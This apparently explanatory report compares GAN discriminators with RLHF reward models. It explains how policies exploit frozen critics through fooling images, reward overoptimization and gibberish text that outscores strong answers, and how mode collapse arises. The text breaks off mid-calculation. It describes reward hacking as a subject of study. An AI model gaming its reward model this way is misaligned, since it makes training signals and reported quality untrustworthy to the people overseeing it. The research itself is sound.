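# What GAN discriminators teach about policies that exploit reward models

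## How GANs and RLHF train a model against a learned critic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to imitate a dataset, most often of photographs. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images, while the discriminator learns to keep telling real images from generated ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

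Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to what people want from it. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do.

GANs and RLHF both train one model to raise the score that another learned model assigns. This report calls the scoring model a critic, whether it is a discriminator or a reward model. (One branch of reinforcement learning uses "critic" for a model that predicts future reward, which this report calls a value function.) A critic only approximates what its builders care about, so an optimizer can raise the score by making better outputs or by making outputs that the critic overrates, which is called exploitation.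 GAN researchers had worked on unreliable critics for years before RLHF became a standard step in building language models. How much of their experience applies to reward models depends on how closely the two set-ups match.

### The GAN game and the optimal discriminator

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that image x is real, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random noise z. The whole game turns on one number, V, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

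V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

E_data is an average over real images, and E_gen is an average over generated images. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability of being real. Only the second term depends on the generator.

In each round of training, the discriminator takes k small steps to increase the objective, using fresh batches of real and generated images, and then the generator takes one step to decrease it. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make it overfit. They also warned that a generator that takes too many steps against an unchanged discriminator starts mapping many different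 noise inputs to the same image. This was an early description of what is now called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of the variety in the real data.

The score is a differentiable function of the pixels, and the pixels are a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule gives the direction in which to move every weight. Early in training, however, the discriminator might give a poor generated image a probability of only 0.001 of being real. That probability comes from passing a raw score through the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the slope of the original loss, log(1 − D), with respect to the raw score has size D, here 0.001. The generator therefore gets almost no signal when its images are worst. The remedy in the 2014 paper is to have the generator maximize log D instead, whose slope is 1 − D, here 0.999. This "non-saturating"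 loss has the same fixed point as the original but much stronger gradients early in training.

What does a discriminator learn if training goes perfectly? Hold the generator fixed, and let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probability densities of image x among real and generated images. Then V is the integral over all x of

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

An unrestricted discriminator can choose its value at each x separately, so it is enough to maximize this expression point by point. Setting the derivative p_data/D − p_gen/(1 − D) to zero gives

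D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_data/p_gen, so the best discriminator's odds that an output is real equal the density ratio, which is the output's probability under the real data divided by its probability under the generator. An image four times as common among the real photographs as among the generated ones gets D* = 0.8, and one equally common in both gets 0.5. The score is therefore relative to a particular generator. A blurry holiday snapshot scores near 1 if the real data contain such snapshots and the generator never makes them, but 0.5 once the generator makes them as often as they appear in the real data.

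Putting D* back into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a symmetric measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. So the game has a single best outcome, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The convergence proof needs networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and small updates made directly to the distribution p_gen. Real training updates network weights instead, and as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out, this removes the convexity that the result depends on. The formula for D* also doesn't define an output for images that neither the data nor the generator ever produces. The network still scores such images, but the theory doesn't constrain those scores, which matters a good deal for exploitation.

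A GAN generator supplies samples but no probabilities, so researchers cannot grade it by the likelihood it gives to held-out data. They mostly use two automatic measures instead. The Inception Score is high when Inception, an image classifier, labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary widely across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the classifier's internal features of real images and the other to its features of generated images, so lower is better. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) lists FIDs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, ranging from 37.11 for DCGAN, an early design, to 2.42 for a version of StyleGAN2.

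### Reward models and the KL penalty

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already been trained on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the process, this model produces two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. The usual method for turning these choices into scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people prefer answer y1 to answer y2 with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)). An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two.

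The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimizes, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the other one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces the two-step recipe, first fit a reward model and then optimize against it, to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the loss, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing. A score of 5 on one question and 3 on another do not show that the first answer is better.

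The policy then trains to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, says the penalty is meant to mitigate overoptimization, the stage at which a critic's score still rises while true quality falls. In the usual arrangement, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*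 (2024), the policy receives the reward once, at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the penalty at every token.

This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, the best policy is π* itself. It is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

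The exponential is steep at the values of β people use. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* settled on β = 0.05 for most runs. At that value, a lead of one reward point multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by e^20, about 485 million. Reward models differ in the range of their scores, so β means little on its own, and a training run need not reach the optimum. Still, the same factor applies whether the extra point reflects real merit or the reward model's error. In the same experiments, 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with a weaker penalty, β = 0.0325, while smaller ones did not, which fits the idea that a more accurate critic can withstand more optimization.

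The formula also shows that a perfect discriminator, frozen after training, could recover the real distribution if the penalty had exactly the right strength. If the reward is the log of the density ratio, log(p_data/p_gen), the reference is the generator that the discriminator trained against, and β = 1, then the optimum is p_gen · p_data/p_gen, which equals p_data. At β = 1/2 the optimum is proportional to p_data²/p_gen, which overshoots by favouring outputs that the old generator produced too rarely. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. These results all assume that the density ratio is right everywhere, including on outputs that were rare in the discriminator's training data.

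### Where the analogy is exact

Several results connect GANs with reinforcement learning by proof, each under its own assumptions.

In imitation learning, a policy learns from an expert's recorded behaviour and receives no reward. One method is to infer a cost function under which the expert's behaviour looks optimal, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that cost. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that the two steps together amount to matching the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's. An occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions a policy encounters. The regularizer, a term that limits the choice of cost function, determines how the mismatch is measured. With no regularizer, the policy must match the expert exactly, which is useless with a handful of demonstrations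 because most situations never occur in them. With one regularizer, the measure of mismatch becomes the GAN discriminator's loss, and the policy minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert, minus a bonus for randomness.

The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and a discriminator that can be any function. The experiments used small neural networks on nine simulated control tasks, so they test whether the method works when those assumptions don't hold. It mostly did, and on the harder physics simulations the learned policies nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On one task, a robot arm that reaches for a target, plain supervised copying needed fewer demonstrations.

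This method has no separate cost function. The discriminator takes its place during training and is discarded at the end. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that the learned reward therefore went unanalysed. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed how to recover the cost in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert produces behaviour x with probability exp(−c(x))/Z, which falls exponentially as the cost c(x) rises. In the formula for D*, they replace p_data with this expression and p_gen with the policy's own density q(x). In the network, this means subtracting log q(x) from the raw score just before the final logistic function.

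The equivalence follows from three facts. First, the value of Z that minimizes the discriminator's loss is a standard sampling estimate of the normalizing constant. Second, with that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient from fitting the cost to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Third, the generator's loss, which is the sum of the original and non-saturating versions, equals the average cost minus the policy's entropy, up to a constant. Minimizing cost minus entropy is the same as maximizing the RLHF objective, reward minus KL, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability.

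The discriminator proposed by Finn and colleagues requires a generator whose density can be calculated. An ordinary image GAN has no such density, but a language model does, because it gives a probability to each token in turn. An ordinary discriminator learns the ratio of the data density to the generator density, which goes out of date when the generator changes. In Finn and colleagues' version, the known generator density accounts for the part that changes, and the learned part converges on the log density of the data, whatever the generator is doing.

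In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) started from actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) improves by following a value function that learns to predict reward. They described a toy environment in which the actor paints an image, the environment shows either that image or a real one at random, and the reward is 1 if the image shown is real. Actor-critic learning in this environment becomes a GAN after a few changes. The actor must be blind, since it could otherwise copy the real image. The value function must use a GAN's classification loss instead of the usual squared error, with the gradients to the actor rescaled to match. The actor must also skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

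In this environment, the actor cannot affect the reward, which averages one half whatever the actor does. The value function is not given this information. It learns which features go with reward, and the actor moves towards them. No extra reward follows, so the value function learns to assign those features a lower value. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial character of GANs to this loop. In RLHF, the policy's answers can get better or worse, and a frozen reward model receives no new evidence that would lower the value it assigns to any feature. The actor-critic description fits GANs exactly, but it stops fitting RLHF at the point where the policy begins to exploit the reward model.

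Discriminators and reward models can also share a loss function. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) consider a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs in which the preferred answer always comes from an expert and the rejected one from a fixed policy. With a flexible enough model, the best score ranks answers by the log density ratio between expert and policy, so a reward model trained on such pairs is a discriminator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator this way to separate a teacher model's answers from a student's, then use it in place of the reward model in standard reinforcement learning software. Image GANs use nearly the same formula. The loss that Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) build on in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* also applies the logistic function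 to the difference in score between a real and a generated image. Since discriminators and reward models can share both a network and a loss, the difference between them is where the pairs come from. In the standard RLHF recipe, both answers come from the same model, so the label has to record somebody's judgement rather than the answers' origin.

### Four questions to ask of each case

A GAN's discriminator is a refitted critic, retrained every round on the generator's current output. RLHF usually trains the reward model once and then fixes its weights, so the policy can keep exploiting any error in this frozen critic. Chi and colleagues identify whether the critic is updated as the difference between their method and conventional reinforcement learning.

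A GAN discriminator represents a data distribution, while an RLHF reward model represents human preferences. This difference largely explains why discriminators are easier to refit during training. Whoever runs the training knows which images are real and which are generated, so refitting a discriminator takes only computation. Refitting a reward model on human preferences takes new judgements from people. The difference also affects whether training has a natural stopping point. When a generator matches the data, the discriminator gives every image a 1/2 probability of being real, and the generator has nothing more to learn from it. Preference scores have no equivalent stopping point, because a higher score always counts as better.

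An image GAN's generator receives the critic's gradients through every pixel, but an RLHF policy receives only scores. Text consists of discrete tokens, and sampling them is not differentiable, so RLHF samples whole answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some conventional wisdom about GANs therefore does not carry over. Wiliński and colleagues note that the argument for the non-saturating loss concerns gradients passing through a differentiable generator, so it does not establish any advantage for a policy that learns from scores. Learning from scores may also be safer, because a gradient points directly toward the critic's nearest error, whereas a policy that receives only scores has to find that error by chance, through sampling.

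The GAN objective does not keep the generator near its starting point, and there would be no reason to, since the generator starts from random weights. RLHF starts from a competent model and penalizes every departure from it. In some runs, the InstructGPT paper added a second anchor by mixing in updates from the model's original training on ordinary text, to repair losses on public language benchmarks. Ho and Ermon instead limited the KL divergence between each policy and the one just before it. This guards against a single bad step but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many steps.

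## Fooling images: optimizing inputs against a fixed classifier

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels, such as "starfish" or "baseball". It becomes a frozen critic when someone adjusts an image to raise one of those probabilities. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with two networks that classified ordinary images well. LeNet, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, mislabelled 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, ranked the correct label first among 1,000 options 57% of the time. The researchers had hoped the optimized images would be recognizable, but most were static or abstract patterns, and the networks still labelled many of them with near certainty.

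### Evolution and gradient ascent

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary search, which keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each label. At every step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the classifier gives the new image a higher probability for any label than it gave that label's current image, the new image replaces the current one. The search uses only the classifier's scores, just as RLHF uses only the reward model's scores.

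The search used two ways of describing an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as a random number and mutates independently. In the pattern-generating encoding, a small network takes the coordinates of each pixel and returns its colour, so one mutation can change the whole picture. The network is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, so the images tend to have symmetries and repeated motifs. There was good reason to expect recognizable pictures from this encoding, because visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used it to breed images of recognizable objects by choosing the ones they liked.

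The other method was gradient ascent. It calculates how the probability of the chosen label changes with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. A GAN's generator learns from the same kind of gradient, but here the gradient changes the image directly.

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it found images that scored 99% or more for 45 labels. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs that it labels correctly. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% on ImageNet, again with mostly unrecognizable images.

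These results bear on whether a policy that learns only from scores is safer than a generator that receives gradients. Blind search through raw pixels did badly on ImageNet, where each image consists of 196,608 numbers, whereas gradient ascent succeeded. But the pattern encoding also used only scores, and its median score was four times as high after a quarter as many generations because it had a better space to search. A language model is more like the pattern encoding than like random pixels, since it already produces structured text before reinforcement learning begins.

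The fooling images often contained features typical of their assigned labels. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars. In photographs, red stitching on white is good evidence of a baseball. The search needed to produce only the features that separate one label from the others, and could leave out the rest of the object. It could also repeat those features, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

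A second classifier catches only some of the first one's errors. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, each gave 64% of the other's fooling images the same label, but only 6% of the images got above 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for about 20% of images. The researchers then optimized images against the average confidence of three networks with different architectures. The search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Averaging made the search harder but left many errors that all three networks shared.

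### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to train a classifier to recognize fooling images. They evolved pattern-encoded images against one network, added them to the training set as an extra class, trained a second network on the enlarged set, and then evolved new images against the second network. This was an early version of a refitted critic, published in the same year as the first GAN paper.

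On MNIST they continued until they had fifteen networks, the original and fourteen retrained ones. They added 6,000 fooling images in the first round, matching the size of each other class, and 1,000 more in each later round, until the fooling class made up about a quarter of the training set. Even so, newly evolved images had a median confidence above 97% against twelve of the fourteen retrained networks. The median fell to 72.52% against the fourth network and 76.13% against the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% in the next round. The error rate on ordinary digits stayed between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout, so testing on ordinary digits would not have revealed the problem.

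On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This required 9,000 images in the fooling class, about seven times as many as in a typical ImageNet class. Without the imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. In an ideal classifier, the odds between two classes equal the ratio of their densities multiplied by the ratio of their sizes, so making the fooling class seven times as large multiplies the odds in its favour by seven for every image. On MNIST, giving the fooling class extra weight brought no benefit.

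Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because pattern-encoded images are easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes. A further test supports this. They gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, a kind it had not seen in training, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, whether or not people could recognize the picture. They did not report testing this network against the direct encoding or gradient ascent, so its resistance may not extend beyond the one kind of fooling image it had trained on.

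A GAN discriminator has an easier task than the networks in the fifteen MNIST rounds, so their poor results may not extend to refitted critics in general. In each round, a fresh search ran for 200 generations against a fixed network, and the network failed if the search found a high-scoring image anywhere. A GAN discriminator only has to give useful feedback on what the generator is producing now, and it gets another update before the generator has changed much. The MNIST experiment is more like an RLHF project that trains a policy to the end, collects its worst outputs, retrains the reward model and starts over.

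### What happens away from the training data

A classifier's training loss is an average over its training images. Static is not among those images, so training never corrects the labels the classifier would give it. The output layer also makes the probabilities of the known labels add up to one, and an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these".

Even a linear classifier with two labels can assign high confidence to inputs far from the data. Let its raw score be s = w·x + b and its probability for "starfish" be σ(s). Suppose real starfish score about 2, which gives a probability of 88%. An image five times as far from the boundary scores 10, which gives 99.995%. No real starfish score that high, but the classifier's confidence keeps growing with distance from the boundary.

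Images have so many pixels that an optimizer can easily find inputs that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. AlexNet takes in crops of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose that a linear classifier takes the same input, that each of its weights has size 0.001, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nudging every number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 154,587 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 7.7, which raises the classifier's confidence from 50% to 99.96%. If the nudges have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02. Random inputs will therefore hardly ever fool this classifier, though an optimizer does so easily. Deep networks aren't linear, but Nguyen and colleagues cite related work that attributes the networks' large regions of false confidence to local linearity combined with many dimensions.

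The leading explanation in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" is the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and divides the whole space of possible images among the labels. A generative model of the joint distribution would also give p(x), the probability of encountering image x, and could lower its confidence when p(x) is tiny. No generative model in 2014 could handle ImageNet, so the paper left the idea untested.

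A GAN discriminator doesn't supply p(x) either, only a density ratio. RLHF does have something similar to p(x), because the reference model in its KL penalty assigns a probability to every answer.

### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

All of this concerns classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the worst loss that a small change to the image can cause:

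minimize E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as those with Euclidean length below some limit. In practice, an inner loop takes a few gradient steps to find a change that raises the loss, and the classifier then trains on the changed image. This makes the classifier rely less on cues that a tiny change can erase.

It also changes what optimization against the classifier produces. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures by using gradient steps to raise a class score, much as in the 2014 gradient ascent experiment, and the resulting images looked like the named objects. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of the class, then took 60 steps to raise the class score while staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image.

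Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet samples had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading GAN. But their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They explain the mismatch by noting that their samples are in effect adversarial examples. Images optimized to get confident predictions from one classifier tend to get them from others too, and the Inception Score rewards confident predictions. The optimizer never used the Inception network but still raised the score beyond what the images' quality justified, so the FID is the fairer guide to how far the samples fell short of BigGAN's.

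The result resembles the class partly because the starting image already had the colours and rough layout of that class. How much the starting image contributed depends on how far the search could move from it. Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart at this resolution, so a limit of 40 keeps the result fairly close to its start. In another demonstration, on a simplified dataset with nine classes, Santurkar and colleagues started from real photographs and allowed a distance of 300, out of a possible maximum of about 388. The results still resembled the target class. A tight distance limit can't easily explain that, but the demonstration doesn't show what the same search would produce from static.

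The robust ImageNet classifier labeled only 45% of images correctly, fewer than AlexNet in 2014, but it was a far better target for optimization. Accuracy on ordinary images is evidently a poor predictor of how well a critic withstands optimization against it.

Robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the right feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained one classifier to tell horses from zebras despite small changes to the image, with a separate limit on the change to each pixel. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and editing zebra images to raise its "horse" score did not turn the zebras into horses as intended. Blue sky is a large, visible feature, so training a classifier to resist tiny changes doesn't stop it from relying on the sky. A reward model that favours long answers would have a similar fault.

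The LessWrong post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes more evidence that robust classifiers come closer to human vision. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to withstand changes to images of length 1, 3 or 10, then optimized changes of up to length 30 against them. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds changed their judgements of what the images showed, while random changes of length 30 had no effect. People therefore share some of the classifiers' remaining errors, at least at a glance.

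One commenter on the post doubted that this success would carry over to judging whether a situation is good. Adversarial training requires specifying which changes an attacker may make and labeling each changed input correctly. For photographs, researchers assume that a tiny change doesn't alter the label. They can't assume this for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse an answer. Adversarial training of reward models therefore needs another way to get labels.

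### The dispute over the highest-scoring face

These questions came up in a 2022 argument about whether AI systems could learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued years earlier that value is fragile. If one component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future by the remaining standards might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows the output of a GAN, almost never have such defects. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but Grace argued that a model trained on many examples makes much smaller errors, and that it might be good enough if AI learned values as well as it had learned faces.

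One reply was that a system asked for the most facelike image possible would produce something not very human. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what "most facelike" should mean. One took it to mean the generator's output at its most probable random input, which for a GAN is all zeros. A version of StyleGAN2 produced a normal face from that input. Another commenter objected that somebody who wants an excellent essay looks for the one that scores highest on some measure of quality, not the most typical one. By that reasoning, the relevant image is the one that a discriminator or classifier scores highest.

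Another commenter predicted that such an image would look at least as strange as the output of DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever features a classifier detects in a picture. They also predicted that if the discriminator stopped training while the generator continued, the generator would drift towards weird, inhuman images. They compared this to reinforcement learning, where the critic stops learning when people stop supplying labels, and the actor is then free to find behaviour that exploits it. The commenter had not tried maximizing a discriminator's score.

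Another participant objected that nobody freezes a discriminator, and that this is why GANs work. The reply was that people avoid freezing it because they know it would fail, and that the example was meant to show the danger of optimizing hard against a model that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The objection is fair for image GANs but has less force for RLHF, where freezing the reward model is normal practice.

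The 2014 results support the forecast for ordinary classifiers, and the work on robust classifiers shows that strange images aren't inevitable. But even a perfect GAN discriminator would be a poor measure of "faceness", for a reason unrelated to adversarial examples. Its score is relative to a particular generator, so the highest-scoring faces are the kind that generator most underproduces, perhaps elderly men in hats. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator scores all faces equally.

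The most useful reply in the thread pointed out that Grace had claimed only that learned models don't leave out important parts of a complex concept, not that discriminators are robust. The generated faces support her claim. But a model can represent faces very well and still be an unreliable scorer when something searches for the inputs it scores highest. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly argues that learning from data makes a system less likely to miss a whole part of what people want, but that a function that is right about nearly all natural inputs may still fail when it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones.

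Participants also disagreed about whether future AI systems would need to search in that way. One argued that planning could work like diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These can combine a model of realistic images with a separate model that steers towards a description, so they don't simply maximize the second model's score. Another commenter replied that this is still optimization, with an added pull towards typical images, and compared it to RLHF with a KL penalty. The pull works well for faces because they are typical of the training data, but it would hinder a plan that has to be unlike anything people have done before.

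### Meaningless text with high rewards

Reward models make errors as blatant as those of the 2014 classifiers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimized text against a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well such models judge answers. The resulting text was a meaningless jumble of code and fragments from several languages. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.48 on average, while the gibberish from two versions of the search averaged 33.64 and 43.78. All 800 samples from the second version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

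Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average lead of 26.3 points in the second version means odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. A second reward model, built on a different language model, gave the two kinds of gibberish average scores of 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5.

Tokens picked at random averaged −3.42 on the first reward model and −7.94 on the second. So these models don't reward nonsense in general, and a developer who tested them on random strings would see sensible scores. As with the nudged pixels, optimization finds high-scoring inputs that are so rare that random sampling would almost never find them.

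Zhang and colleagues ran their search without a KL penalty, so their result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLHF. With a penalty of β = 0.05, a lead of 26.3 points multiplies an answer's odds by e^526. But suppose the reference model gives each token of a 1,000-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand, and each token of an equally long sensible answer a probability of one in three. The gibberish is then less likely under the reference model by a factor of about e^5800, which far outweighs its lead in reward. Repetitive gibberish would be penalized less, since a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated string. Even so, a policy trained with the usual penalty is much more likely to exploit reward model errors that occur on fluent, ordinary-looking text.

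## Mode collapse in GANs and loss of diversity in RLHF

Fooling images are bad outputs that a critic overrates. A generator can also fail by making only a few kinds of output, even if each one looks good. A GAN trained on handwritten digits may draw convincing 1s and 7s but never a 4, and a GAN that makes pictures from captions may return nearly the same picture every time. This failure is called "mode collapse" because, in statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one of the ten digits.

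Language models also lose variety during RLHF, and people often call this mode collapse too. Both failures begin when the optimizer concentrates on whatever the critic scores highest. The outcome then depends on whether the critic changes.

### Why the generator collapses and then moves on

Suppose first that the discriminator is fixed. The generator's loss is an average over noise inputs, and each input's term depends only on the score of the image it produces. The generator therefore does best by mapping every input to the image with the highest score. If several images tie for the highest score, producing only one of them does as well as producing any mixture of them, so the loss still doesn't reward variety.

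Even if the discriminator is retrained to be optimal after every change in the generator, the two networks can fail to settle. Suppose half the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and treat each kind as a single image. If the generator makes only cats, the optimal discriminator gives cats a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3, and dogs a score of 1. The generator's best response is to switch entirely to dogs. The retrained discriminator then gives dogs 1/3 and cats 1, so the generator switches back to cats and the cycle repeats.

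An even split would end the cycle, because the discriminator would then score both animals at 1/2. But a discriminator that gives 1/2 to everything would score output that was all cats just as highly. If the generator drifts away from the even split, the discriminator can bring it back only by changing its scores in response.

The cycle arises because the generator shifts fully to its best response before the discriminator updates. If it shifted a few percent of its output at a time, the discriminator would lower the score of dogs before the cats disappeared, and the generator and discriminator would converge on the even split. The 2014 convergence proof assumes such small shifts, but a real generator's images all depend on the same weights, so one update can change much of its output at once.

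*On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* looks at the same loop from the discriminator's side. Each new version of the generator gives the discriminator a new task, and neural networks tend to lose what they learned on old tasks when they train on new ones. The paper finds that the discriminator forgets more when successive tasks differ more, and that this forgetting can keep training from converging. In the example with cats and dogs, even a perfect discriminator would raise its score for cats once the generator stopped making them, since the score is relative to the current generator. Forgetting can make this worse by erasing what the discriminator had learned about flaws in the earlier cats. Training the discriminator on generated images from all past rounds would help with both problems, because the cats and dogs would average out over a full cycle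 and both would score about 1/2.

### Letting the generator anticipate the reply

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz et al., 2016) showed the cycling on two-dimensional data. The real points came from eight small Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster without settling.

To fix this, they computed the generator's loss against the discriminator as it would be a few updates later. The training program simulates several discriminator updates, then calculates the generator's loss and passes gradients back through the simulated updates. The generator's gradient therefore includes the effect that changing the generator would have on the discriminator's future weights. The program then discards the simulated updates and updates the real discriminator one step as usual. With ten simulated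 updates, the generator produced samples across all eight clusters.

The example of cats and dogs shows why this works. The generator is trained to minimize the game's objective V. The current discriminator gives dogs a score near 1, so switching from cats to dogs seems to lower V enormously. But once the discriminator has fully adjusted, V is −0.95 whether the generator makes all cats or all dogs, so the switch gains nothing. An even split gives −1.39, the lowest value possible. A generator that takes the discriminator's adjustment into account can therefore lower V by making both animals.

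Simulating ten critic updates per generator step takes little compute for points in a plane but a lot for large image networks. The method also requires that a program can calculate the critic's next update. If a reward model's next update depends on new human judgements, simulating it requires predicting those judgements.

### Critics that see several samples at once

Another remedy is to change the discriminator's input. A convincing image of a cat looks the same whether the generator produced it once or a million times. A discriminator can still learn that cats have become too common among the generated images, but the evidence is spread across many separate examples.

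*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) introduced minibatch discrimination, which gives the discriminator information about how similar the images in a batch are. The discriminator compares its internal features for each image with those for every other image in the batch, adds up the closeness values, and attaches the totals to that image's features before the final layers. Near-duplicates produce much larger totals than real photographs do. The discriminator can learn to use this difference, and its gradients then push the generator to produce more varied images.

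*PacGAN* (2017) uses a simpler design called packing. The discriminator receives several samples together, either all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack a single label. The paper uses a result from statistical hypothesis testing to prove that packing penalizes generators with mode collapse more heavily, and its experiments on standard datasets also showed less collapse.

A small calculation shows where the extra penalty comes from. Suppose the real data contain the ten digits equally often. Generator A never makes two of the digits and makes the other eight equally often. Generator B makes all ten, but five of them 6% of the time each and the other five 14% of the time each. Assume that every digit looks perfect, so that only the frequencies can reveal where a sample came from. With equal numbers of real and generated packs, the best possible discriminator would have these accuracies:

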